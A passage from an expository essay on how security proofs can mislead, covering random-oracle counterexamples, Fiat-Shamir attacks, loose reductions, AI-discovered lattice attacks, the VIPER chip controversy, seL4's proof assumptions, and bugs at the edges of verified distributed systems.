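Researchers who work on proofs have sometimes found an attack before a protocol was deployed. In 2015, while version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, was still a draft, Cédric Fournet wrote to its designers on behalf of miTLS, a project to build a verified implementation. He described how an attacker might shift the draft's sequence numbers and cut off the first messages of a connection, which is the idea behind Terrapin. Fournet thought the attack would probably make the handshake fail, but the designers still changed the draft to reset the sequence numbers to zero with each new key. Eight years later, Terrapin did not affect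 TLS. Bäumer and colleagues suggest that SSH could benefit from a similar redesign, with implementers and specialists in formal analysis working together before deployment.

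## Idealised hash functions, parameter sizes and hardness assumptions

Attackers succeeded against SSH and WPA2 by doing things the proofs had left out. A correct reduction can also give little assurance because of its own mathematics. It may treat a hash function as perfectly random, lose so much efficiency that it guarantees nothing at real key sizes, or assume the hardness of a problem that turns out to be easier than cryptographers believed.

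### The random oracle model

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. Many efficient schemes hash a message before signing or encrypting it, and cryptographers often can't prove these schemes secure from any precise property of the hash function. In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed proving them secure in the random oracle model instead. In this model, everyone, including the attacker, can consult a public box that returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. The proof assumes this box, which developers replace with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

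No theorem justifies replacing a random oracle with a real hash function. SHA-256 has a short program that anyone can read, while the only full description of a random oracle is a table of all its answers. Bellare and Rogaway warned against taking a proof in the random oracle model as a guarantee for an implementation. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi noted in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) that many researchers still believed such a proof at least ruled out "structural flaws". They then constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

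A simplified version of their idea starts with any secure signature scheme and adds one rule. Before signing a message m, the signer runs m as a program, with m as its input, and compares the output with the hash of m. If they match, the signer reveals the secret key. If the hash function is a random oracle with 256-bit answers, the attacker must write a program that predicts an answer nobody has seen yet, and each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. With SHA-256, the attacker can submit the code of SHA-256 as the message. Run on its own text, this program outputs the hash of that text, so the signer reveals the key.

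Nobody would deploy such a signer, and Canetti and his co-authors call their schemes "unnatural". But they also showed how to turn any scheme that is secure in the model into another that is just as secure there but has no secure implementation. Both schemes can be proved secure in the model, so confidence in the ordinary one has to come partly from elsewhere, for example from seeing that it never runs code supplied by an attacker. For more than twenty years, defenders of the model could reply that the known failures involved schemes designed to fail.

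### Proving false statements

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov weakened that reply in their 2025 paper "How to Prove False Statements". They attacked a kind of proof system that lets one computer prove to another that a program produced a certain output, without the second computer rerunning the program. Some blockchain projects use such systems so that one machine does a computation and many others check it with little computation of their own.

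In the original form of these systems, the verifier sends random challenges, and the prover can't cheat because it doesn't know them in advance. The Fiat-Shamir transformation removes this interaction by having the prover compute each challenge itself, as a hash of everything it has sent so far. If the hash function is a random oracle, these challenges are as unpredictable as the verifier's. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, describes the earlier counterexamples to this method as contrived and credits the 2025 paper with attacking a natural class of protocols. That paper attacked a popular design based on the GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer.

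A toy case with two output numbers, u and v, shows how the attack works. Suppose the prover falsely claims that both are zero. The verifier picks a random number r and checks whether u(1 − r) + vr equals zero, as it would if the claim were true. If u and v are not both zero, at most one of the 2¹²⁸ possible values of r passes, so the prover has almost no chance of passing the check.

Under Fiat-Shamir, however, r is a hash, and the program being examined can compute hashes too. The attacker writes a program that computes r and outputs u = r and v = r − 1. The check gives r(1 − r) + (r − 1)r, which is always zero. The claim is false because u and v can never both be zero, but the prover can complete the remaining steps honestly and the verifier accepts.

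Khovratovich and his colleagues extended this to any program and any desired output. They could write a second program that behaves identically to the first on every input, and still produce an accepted proof that it gave the desired output. Testing the second program would not expose the attack, because the attack depends on how the program is written.

The attack works without breaking the hash function, but the attacker must be able to choose or alter the program, and the program must be able to compute the hash. It therefore doesn't affect users who fix a trusted program beforehand, or ordinary digital signatures built with Fiat-Shamir, which involve no such program. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the situation "still highly contrived", but concluded that general proofs of security for Fiat-Shamir are now impossible. Designers will need a separate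 argument for each protocol for why an attacker can't feed it a program that computes its own challenges.

### An idealised curve in Bluetooth

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, argue that random oracles have caused less practical trouble than models that ignore the particular structure of a mathematical group, and give Bluetooth pairing as an example. Two devices, Alice and Bob, exchange points A and B on an elliptic curve, each computed from a secret number, and derive a shared key from them. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two match. The six digits depend on the x-coordinates of A and B but not the y-coordinates.

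Yehuda Lindell's 2009 proof for this procedure treated A and B as abstract objects without coordinates, so the six digits in the proof depended on the whole of each point. In 2018 Biham and Neumann described an attack in which someone between the devices replaces both y-coordinates with zero. The displays still match. Each altered point lies on a different curve, where multiplying it by any even number gives the group's zero element. If both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices compute a key of zero, which the attacker knows. Koblitz and Menezes report that the attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

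### What a loose reduction leaves

A proof without idealised components can still guarantee too little. Suppose a reduction turns any attack that takes time T into a solution of the hard problem that takes time T × L. The factor L is the reduction's tightness gap, and cryptographers call a reduction tight if L is close to 1. If the fastest method for the hard problem takes time S, then T × L is at least S, so the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least time S/L.

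If a problem takes 2¹²⁸ operations to solve and L = 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ operations, which is still a great deal of work. If L = 2⁸⁰, the guarantee drops to 2⁴⁸ operations, which an ordinary computer can do in about a day. A designer can compensate with a larger key, which makes the system slower. But people who choose key sizes often look only at S, and a one-line summary such as "as hard as factoring" leaves L out.

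Koblitz and Menezes illustrate the problem with the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long stream of random-looking bits. The generator squares the seed modulo N, a product of two large primes, outputs the last bit of the result, then squares that result and repeats. It can output several bits per step to run faster. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers (2005), in *Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator*, recount that two earlier teams had proved that outputting O(log log N) bits per step is safe. This asymptotic result describes how the safe number of bits grows with N, but gives no figure for any particular N.

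Rough arithmetic shows what a guarantee for a particular N might look like, even at one bit per step. Suppose an attacker can distinguish 10 million output bits from truly random ones with an advantage of 1 per cent. The standard argument turns this into a predictor of a single bit, but it divides the advantage by the number of bits, leaving 10⁻⁹. To factor N, the reduction needs square roots modulo N, as with Rabin's scheme, and finding them requires reliable bits. It gets these by running the predictor repeatedly and taking a majority vote. With an advantage of δ, this takes about 1/δ² runs, which here is 10¹⁸, or roughly 2⁶⁰.

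By a common estimate, factoring a 1,024-bit N takes about 2⁸⁰ operations. Dividing by 2⁶⁰ leaves 2²⁰, so the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than about a million operations, which a laptop performs in about a millisecond. The actual bound is even lower, because this calculation ignores the work of assembling a whole square root from its bits. Koblitz and Menezes call guarantees with gaps this large meaningless for practical parameter sizes.

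A large L may only reflect a wasteful proof and does not mean that a fast attack exists. Nobody knows how to predict Blum-Blum-Shub at these sizes without factoring N, for example. Cryptographers therefore disagree about how much tightness matters. In some settings, though, an attacker can exploit the loss. Suppose 2³² users each hold a 128-bit key for a MAC, a keyed checksum like the one in SSH, and all of them compute it for the same message. An attacker who wants any one user's key can try keys at random and compare each result with all the users' checksums. The expected number of attempts falls from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁹⁶. Extending a proof about one user to all of them loses a factor equal to the number of users, and in this case an attacker gains the same factor.

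### When the hard problem gets easier

The remaining number in the guarantee is S, the difficulty of the underlying problem. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on S for the problems behind public-key cryptography, so cryptographers estimate S from the best known attacks. Anthropic published a new attack on 30 November 2026.

These problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of them, learning with errors (LWE), is the problem of finding a list of secret whole numbers from many linear equations that are all slightly wrong. No known method solves it efficiently, even on a quantum computer, which could factor large numbers quickly. Generic LWE requires large keys. Module-LWE makes the equations follow a repeating algebraic pattern, so a short key can describe many of them. The size of a Module-LWE problem depends on the degree n of each structured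 component and the rank k, which is the number of components.

The US standards agency, NIST, based its ML-KEM standard for agreeing on keys and its ML-DSA standard for signatures on Module-LWE. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that ML-KEM already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage. ML-KEM's security proof also uses random oracles.

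An internal model at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed rank, it runs in n^O(log n) time, which eventually grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the work before publication. According to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible.

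Ignoring some smaller factors, the panel gives the running time as n^(poly(k) × log(n)), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. Both standards use n = 256. If poly(k) were 1 and no constants mattered, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ operations, which is alarmingly few. The panel estimated that attacking the smallest keys would actually take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so nearly all of the running time comes from factors left unspecified by the term "quasi-polynomial".

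The speedup also applies as n grows, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising k and keeping n fixed. Some early readers missed how much this matters. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Module-LWE could no longer count as "quantumly hard", though he said current encryption was in no imminent danger. He added an update after the paper appeared, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce this growth.

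The reductions to Module-LWE did not change, and they stay valid however easy the problem becomes, but if it becomes easy enough, the theorem no longer gives a reason to trust the scheme. The evidence about S changed in November. On 3 December NIST (2026) stated that it "remains confident" in its standards, while Anthropic said that its "long-term confidence" in the two had fallen. These statements are compatible because NIST was describing the current security of the standards, while Anthropic was considering what others may build on the new method. The known attacks on the standards are no easier to carry out than before, but CIRG expects improvements to the method soon.

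Confidence that a problem is hard comes mostly from failed attempts to solve it. Those failures count for less once someone finds a technique that earlier researchers didn't have, so the new attack weakens the case for structured lattices even though it is useless in practice. The same project strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, because Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on them and no better conventional attack on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured systems.

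An assumption can also fail completely with almost no practical effect. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that no algorithm can solve satisfiability, a basic logic puzzle, much faster than exponential time. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems depend on it. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm differs from exhaustive search only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the algorithm does not help programmers solve real instances. The theorems that assumed the hypothesis are still valid, but their premise is false.

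By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. An announcement that AI has "broken" a hardness assumption could refer to either kind of result, and the only way to tell which is to check how much computation the attack needs at real key sizes.

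Outsiders can't always see the latest evidence. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that, according to US agencies, AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. If companies keep successful attacks private, the public record of failed attacks makes problems look harder than they are. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. It also recommended hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that one failed assumption need not expose the user. Ryan advised people already using the standards to change nothing for now, because mistakes in a hurried replacement are a bigger risk than the new attack.

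### The quarrel over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a long series of papers criticising such proofs in 2004. They call "provable security" an oxymoron because nobody can be certain that communications are secure. They object mainly to how the word "proof" affects readers. Non-specialists assume that a proved theorem is certain and too technical to question, so they neither doubt it nor read it. Koblitz and Menezes would prefer "argument", which suggests something an educated person can follow and dispute.

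Oded Goldreich, one of the three who had constructed the random oracle counterexamples, replied in "On Post-Modern Cryptography" (2006) that the critique rested on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical research. Ivan Damgård's "A 'Proof-Reading' of Some Issues in Cryptography" (2007) was more conciliatory and urged both theorists and practitioners to think harder about what security results mean in applications. Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs for falling short of pure mathematics.

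Koblitz and Menezes agree with Katz on that point. They accept that proofs make designers more precise and rule out whole categories of attack, and that an obstacle in a proof can reveal a weakness in the protocol. They add a final step after the proof, in which someone tells practitioners exactly what the theorem guarantees. The two camps disagree less about the logic than about how often researchers do this well.

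Their best evidence that a proof can do harm is HMQV, a method for agreeing on keys. Hugo Krawczyk derived it from an older method, MQV, and dropped a check on public keys because it seemed unnecessary for his proof. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack. The proof turned out to be flawed, and some versions of HMQV were open to that attack. Menezes helped design MQV, so he is not a neutral witness, but the case fits the fear of De Millo and colleagues that confidence in a proof leads designers to remove safeguards.

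Replacing "proof" with "argument" would do less good than Koblitz and Menezes hope. It might make readers more sceptical, but it would also obscure the fact that mathematicians can settle the reduction but not the assumptions. And calling the result that Blum-Blum-Shub is as hard to predict as N is to factor an "argument" doesn't tell readers that, with a 1,024-bit N and 10 million bits of output, the guarantee covers only attacks of up to about a million operations.

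## Proofs about hardware and operating systems: VIPER and seL4

A program depends on the kernel beneath it, the kernel depends on a compiler and a processor, and the processor depends on logic gates. Anyone who verifies a computer has to stop at one of these layers and trust the rest. VIPER, a British microprocessor of the 1980s, became notorious because its promoters described a proof that extended down to the logic gates when no such proof existed. The developers of the seL4 kernel finished their chain of proofs and published its assumptions, but many people still thought it covered the whole machine.

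### VIPER's four levels

By the 1980s computers were taking over control of aircraft and nuclear power stations, and no test could cover every combination of their inputs and internal states. Installing three computers protects against a broken part but not against a design mistake that all three share. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that in 1986 an advisory council to the UK Cabinet Office suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths.

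John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER for such systems at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory. The name stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. They kept the chip simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made it halt whenever it detected an error. A direct proof that the gates did what the specification required was beyond the methods of the time, so they described the chip at four levels and planned to link them by proof:

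- **Level A, the top-level specification**, is a function that takes the contents of the memory and the registers a programmer can see, and returns their contents after one instruction.
- **Level B, the major-state machine**, breaks each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic.
- **Level C, the block model**, is a diagram of the main components, with a formal description of what each one computes.
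- **Level D, the gate-level design**, is detailed enough to control the equipment that makes the masks for manufacturing the chip.

### Which links had proofs

Cullyer proved the link between levels A and B by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn, a verification researcher at the University of Cambridge, then spent six months producing a machine-checked version with more than a million logical steps, and found that level B was wrong. Among other errors, it checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Cullyer's proof had missed this. The chips did not have the fault, because level B was used only in the proof and not in the design.

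Cohn corrected level B, completed the proof, and reported it in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor: The First Level* (1987). Anyone who cites the report without its subtitle overclaims what was proved. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn wrote that verification at this level "does not actually ensure very much". Both levels use the same unexamined expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would succeed whatever that unit computed.

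Cohn next tried to link level C directly to level A. RSRE had supplied level C partly as formulas and partly as a drawing. She had to combine them into one formal description, guessing some of the connections from matching names. Her first attempt swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty description and found the mistake only later, by unsystematic inspection.

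By May 1988, Cohn had used a partial proof of more than seven million steps to work out what every instruction does to the registers of level C. She had not proved that these results agree with level A. For addition, level A keeps the last 32 bits of a 34-bit sum, and level C keeps the last 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. These are fairly obviously equal, but her proof software had no theory of bit strings to prove it, and for other instructions the agreement was much less clear. She stopped there because finishing would have taken much more work and held little research interest. RSRE's designers looked through her results and saw no obvious errors.

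RSRE relied on a kind of simulation called intelligent exhaustion for the link between C and D. The simulator runs the gates and the block description side by side and allows an input to be "unknown". An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so a single 0 makes the output 0 whatever the other inputs are. A gate with 32 inputs therefore needs only 33 tests, rather than the more than four billion needed to test every combination. One test sets every input to 1, and each of the other 32 sets a different input to 0 and leaves the rest unknown.

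Testing is as good as a proof if the tests cover every case. The NASA-commissioned review by Brock and Hunt (1991), *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found that RSRE had never shown that its roughly 6,000 test patterns did. The method also works poorly for addition, where a carry can depend on every lower digit. Checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, or about 64 for four bits and 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the slices worked together. It had also translated the block descriptions by hand between the simulator's language and the logic that Cohn used, without proving that the two versions meant the same thing.

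So the only complete formal proof linked level A to level B, and it was not part of the route from A to the gates, because Cohn's unfinished proof bypassed B. The simulations did expose errors in the early gate designs that RSRE thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. In August 1989 RSRE repeated the gate-level check on a newer version of the chip with a better tool, which confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs for it to handle.

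Even a complete chain of proofs would have left out much of what made VIPER attractive for dangerous jobs. Level A describes only how the chip processes instructions. It omits what happens when an operator resets the chip, or when the chip halts because the memory has failed to respond in time, so no proof against level A could show that VIPER does either correctly. Level A also doesn't define signed numbers. A programmer who adds two signed numbers wants to know that the result is the true sum unless the chip reports an overflow, but Brock and Hunt pointed out that this requirement couldn't even be stated in the specification.

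### What Cohn objected to

RSRE's designers wrote in their main technical account that they had used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification". MacKenzie notes that the paper also made clear that part of the chain was still under construction. The advertisements were less careful, and one promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another said the gate-level design had been proven to conform. The technical press reported that mathematicians had shown VIPER to be free of design faults.

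Cohn quoted both advertisements and wrote that the first was perhaps only loosely worded, since nobody can prove anything about a chip as a physical object. She wrote that the second could be called false, because to her knowledge nobody had completed a formal proof at or near the gate level. She warned that such statements could have catastrophic results if people took them as assurances that the design could not fail.

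Like De Millo and colleagues and Fetzer before her, Cohn argued more broadly that no proof can show that a specification captures what the designers had in mind, or that a description matches a piece of silicon. She had direct evidence that these links were weak. The manufacturers were already building chips when she began work on level B, and they seem to have worked from different design documents. That is why the errors she found never reached the chips, but it also means that a proof about her descriptions gave limited assurance about the chips themselves.

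Cohn therefore wanted anyone who called a device "verified" to specify the level down to which it was verified, the behaviours covered and the assumptions made. She supported verification but guessed, as a non-expert in reliability, that this kind of abstract correctness contributed relatively little to the safety of real systems. She wrote that the word "verified" should "under no circumstances be allowed to confer a false sense of security".

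Brock and Hunt concluded that engineers had simulated VIPER extensively and checked it informally, but that it "has not been formally verified". Their employer was developing its own verified processor, so they had an interest in the comparison. However, Cullyer had written "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft. In a foreword to the report, Kershaw said that the team remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips, but accepted that strict mathematics did not justify claiming a proof of any physical device.

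### The lawsuit by Charter Technologies

By then several companies had invested money on the strength of the claim. The first civilian customer, Teknis, was building a signalling and level-crossing system for Australian railways, and in July 1990 it threatened legal action for misrepresentation. *Computer Weekly* reported the threat in an article that Windley (1990) forwarded to a research mailing list as *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. The ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words". RSRE had received Cohn's second report, *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (1988), when it came out in May 1988. Charter Technologies, a small Worcester firm licensed to sell VIPER's software tools, said that nobody showed it her findings until mid-1989.

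In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging negligent misrepresentation of the chip's capabilities and its likely market. Charter said the design had not been proven and that it had wasted money, staff and time as a result. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the case, according to an article from *The Independent* reprinted in the RISKS Digest (1991). The article gave 4 June as the date for Charter's voluntary liquidation.

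The High Court therefore never ruled on what counts as a proof. It is hard to say how much the overclaim contributed to Charter's failure. Its managing director blamed losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. Nobody had found a design fault in a VIPER chip, but VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses, and buyers preferred familiar processors whose faults they knew.

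In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) treated the affair as a disagreement about the meaning of "proof". After the case collapsed, Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended the designers by arguing that if only a formal derivation counts as a proof, then most of mathematics is unproven. The informal standards that satisfy mathematicians, he said, should satisfy engineers too.

Thomas was right that a proof need not be machine-checked, but this doesn't justify the advertisements' claims. The main gaps in VIPER's chain were missing steps, such as showing that the test patterns covered every case, which a mathematician would object to even in an informal proof. In April 1991 the ministry itself issued a standard for safety-critical software, in which it distinguished a "Formal Proof" from a "Rigorous Argument" of the kind found in scientific journals and stated that a Rigorous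 Argument was no substitute for a Formal Proof.

### The chain of proofs behind seL4

seL4's developers built a longer chain than VIPER's and completed it. A kernel controls which program can use which memory, so a fault in it can expose every program on the machine. In seL4, each program holds capabilities, which are tokens that it can't forge and that give it specified rights over specified objects. The proofs connect security properties at the top to the machine code at the bottom.

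| Link | What the proof shows | Completed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification to C code | The code does only what the specification allows | 2009 | About 25 person-years |
| Integrity to specification | No program changes data without permission | 2011 | About 10 person-months |
| Confidentiality to specification | No program learns data without permission, timing aside | 2012 | About 51 person-months |
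| C code to machine code | The compiled kernel behaves as the C code does | After 2009 | Mostly automatic tools |

The proof of 2009 shows what computer scientists call refinement. For every starting state and every sequence of events,

*behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows.*

A property that holds for every behaviour the specification allows therefore holds for the code too. The later proofs took much less effort because researchers could reason about the specification, which is far simpler than the C code.

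Confidentiality needs more care because refinement can fail to preserve it. Suppose the specification requires only that a certain call return 0 or 1. A kernel that returns one bit of another program's secret key satisfies it. Toby Murray, Daniel Matichuk and their co-authors, who describe the proof in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, therefore had to remove every choice the specification left open that a program could observe. This took about 23 of the 51 person-months. The finished confidentiality proof was 27,756 lines long and applied to the 8,830 lines of C that then made up the kernel.

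The work also exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. A program that gives up its own capability may be able to tell whether the object survived, and so whether a program in another compartment still holds one. Rather than rewrite the kernel, the developers required whoever sets up the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between compartments, where no program can reach it, so that no program ever holds the last one. They also required all interrupts except the timer to be off. The theorem covers only systems set up this way.

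seL4's developers now have proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but not every property on every platform. In all verified configurations, the C code meets the specification. Only some also have proofs of the machine code, the security properties, or the software that sets up the system's permissions at start-up. An older statement by the project described the machine-code proof as covering the Arm and 64-bit RISC-V versions. Versions that run on several processor cores at once are unverified, and so is support for VT-x, Intel's hardware for running virtual machines. A buyer who hears that seL4 is verified still needs to ask which configuration the seller means.

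### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's assumptions. Two of them concern code that the developers wrote but did not verify. On Arm, about 340 lines of assembly language handle kernel entry, kernel exit and direct hardware access. About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and put it into its starting state. Programmers have reviewed both by hand. The developers verified an earlier version of the boot code, but only at the design level.

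The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as modelled, has not been tampered with, and runs within its rated conditions. The kernel must actively manage some of this hardware, including the caches, which hold recently used data, and the translation lookaside buffer, which holds recently used address translations. If the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program but leaves the old translation in the buffer, the program may still be able to reach that page. The model omits the caches and the buffer, and the proofs assume that the assembly code manages both correctly, in which case they don't affect the kernel's behaviour.

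The developers also acknowledge a weaker part of the proof itself. Address translation can change how the kernel reads its own memory, so they worked out conditions under which this causes no trouble and proved that the kernel meets them. No software checked that the conditions were complete, so readers have to trust the developers about that.

The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) has the largest practical consequences. Network cards and disk controllers often write to memory without going through the processor, which bypasses the kernel's protections. A faulty driver could tell such a device to overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that these devices are absent or well behaved, so in practice someone must also verify their drivers. Murray and colleagues ruled out DMA altogether for their confidentiality proof.

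The seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels. One such channel exists because the kernel can't switch compartments in the middle of a system call. A program can make a call just before its turn ends and delay the next compartment's turn. A program in that compartment can measure the delay and read it as a signal. Shared caches provide another channel, because a program can tell from the speed of its own memory accesses whether another program has displaced its data.

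The confidentiality proof formally assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can pass. seL4's developers state that they know this is false. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. Most lists of assumptions contain things their authors hope are true, so a reader who skims this one could easily miss that it includes an assumption known to be false.

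### The covert channel of 2012

Murray and colleagues finished the confidentiality proof in November 2012. They warned in their paper that the proof might still hold even if one program could leave a message for the next in the processor's registers. This could happen if someone moved seL4 to a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them when switching between compartments.

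Within a month after they wrote this, Anna Lyons found such a channel, as Murray and van Oorschot recount. It was on ARMv6, the platform for which the developers had verified seL4, rather than on a new processor.

This state was the exclusive monitor, which helps programs share data safely. When a program reads a memory location with a special load instruction, the monitor records the read. A matching store instruction then succeeds only if the record is still there. seL4 did not clear the record when it switched between programs. In principle, a sender could signal one bit by choosing whether to execute the special load just before a switch. The receiver could then attempt the store and learn the bit from whether it succeeded.

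The proof missed this because the developers' hardware model included only the parts of the processor that the kernel uses, and the kernel never uses the monitor. If the kernel had read hidden state that affected a result, the proof would have exposed a choice that the specification left open. State that the kernel never uses does not appear in the proof at all, even though user programs can read and change it.

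The seL4 developers had described the weakness accurately but did not know that their own platform had it. Readers knew from the warning what kind of gap to look for, but someone still had to compare the model with the processor to find it. The developers later did this more systematically. They took a detailed model of the Arm instruction set, which other researchers had tested against real chips, and used a proof to search it for any other state the kernel needed to clear.

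### What row-hammer and Spectre changed

Arm's manual describes the exclusive monitor, but Row-hammer and Spectre exploit behaviour that the manuals do not specify and that few programmers knew about. The two attacks affect the conclusions of seL4's proofs in different ways.

Row-hammer attacks flip bits in memory that nothing has written to, which all the seL4 proofs assume cannot happen. If a malicious program could flip a bit in one of the kernel's address-translation tables, it might gain access to another program's memory without making a request that the kernel could refuse. Integrity would then fail on that machine, and the kernel would no longer match its specification, even though the C code was exactly what the developers had verified.

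Spectre leaks the contents of memory without changing them. The attacker gives the victim's code a table index that is out of bounds. Before the bounds check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte and uses it to choose another address to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the second load has already changed the cache. The attacker then times memory accesses to find out which address the processor loaded, which reveals the secret. The confidentiality proof had explicitly excluded leaks through timing five years before Spectre became public.

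Row-hammer and Spectre refute the claim that most users care about, that any ordinary computer running a verified seL4 keeps its programs isolated. They do not refute the theorem, because memory that suffers from row-hammer does not behave as the model describes, and Spectre uses a channel that the proved property does not cover.

Murray and colleagues had already accepted that operators of commodity processors could at best reduce the information that timing channels carry, for example by flushing the caches at each switch. Spectre made doing so more urgent by showing that an attacker could use a timing channel to extract secrets from a program that was not trying to send them.

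### An "unhackable" kernel and a short list

Murray and van Oorschot counted thousands of popular descriptions of seL4 as "unhackable", but the project's own documents offer little support for that claim. On an older page, seL4's developers explain that formal proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The current list of assumptions ends with a reminder that a cosmic ray can change memory and that mathematics gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world. The confidentiality paper describes its result as strong evidence, not an iron-clad statement of general security.

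The researchers' summaries can still mislead. The abstract of that same paper lists the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code as assumed correct, then continues, "We prove everything else." A reader who stops there would not learn that interrupts must be off or that devices must not use DMA. The abstract later mentions covert channels that the proof doesn't cover, and the introduction gives the other conditions. Unlike the proof that VIPER's advertisers claimed, this one was completed, but people may repeat the sentence without its conditions.

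seL4's developers reject the idea that their assumptions are a list of defects. Like Klein in 2009, they regard the short list as the main benefit of the proof, since it spares an auditor most of the code. Experience supports them. seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code depart from the specification. In the same configurations they have found small defects in every category of unproved material, including the boot code and the assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. The remaining faults were where the list told people to look.

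The figure of zero is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because it counts only departures from the specification. Lyons's channel would not count, because the code met the specification and the fault was in the hardware model. The project's argument also works much better for some items than for others. A careful programmer can read 340 lines of assembly. "The hardware works correctly" is just as short to state, but it covers both the exclusive monitor and row-hammer, and checking it would mean examining a processor and memory chips whose detailed designs manufacturers usually keep secret.

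## Bugs at the edge of formally verified code

The pattern that seL4's developers report also appears in distributed systems, a compiler, cryptographic libraries and a compression program. Code with finished proofs had few bugs. Most of the bugs were in the surrounding code, tools and specifications, and users often couldn't tell which parts had been proved.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

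A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that it can keep running when one of them crashes. The servers follow a protocol to agree on the order of updates, and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a total of 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and ran the systems under a fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of unusual inputs or events. The fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and produced spurious system errors.

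| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specifications | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interface code connects the verified part of a system to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 bugs in this code could make a server crash or hang.

One bug was in how Verdi's server reads requests. TCP, the internet's usual method for delivering data reliably, delivers bytes in order but not necessarily all at once, so a server reading a 3,000-byte request might get only the first 1,400 bytes from one call. Verdi's interface code was written as if a single call returned the whole request, so it tried to decode the fragment and crashed. The fix is to store the bytes until the request is complete. The proof did not cover this step because it starts from complete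 requests. The 2002 model of SSH also left out piecemeal delivery, which an attacker could use to recover text.

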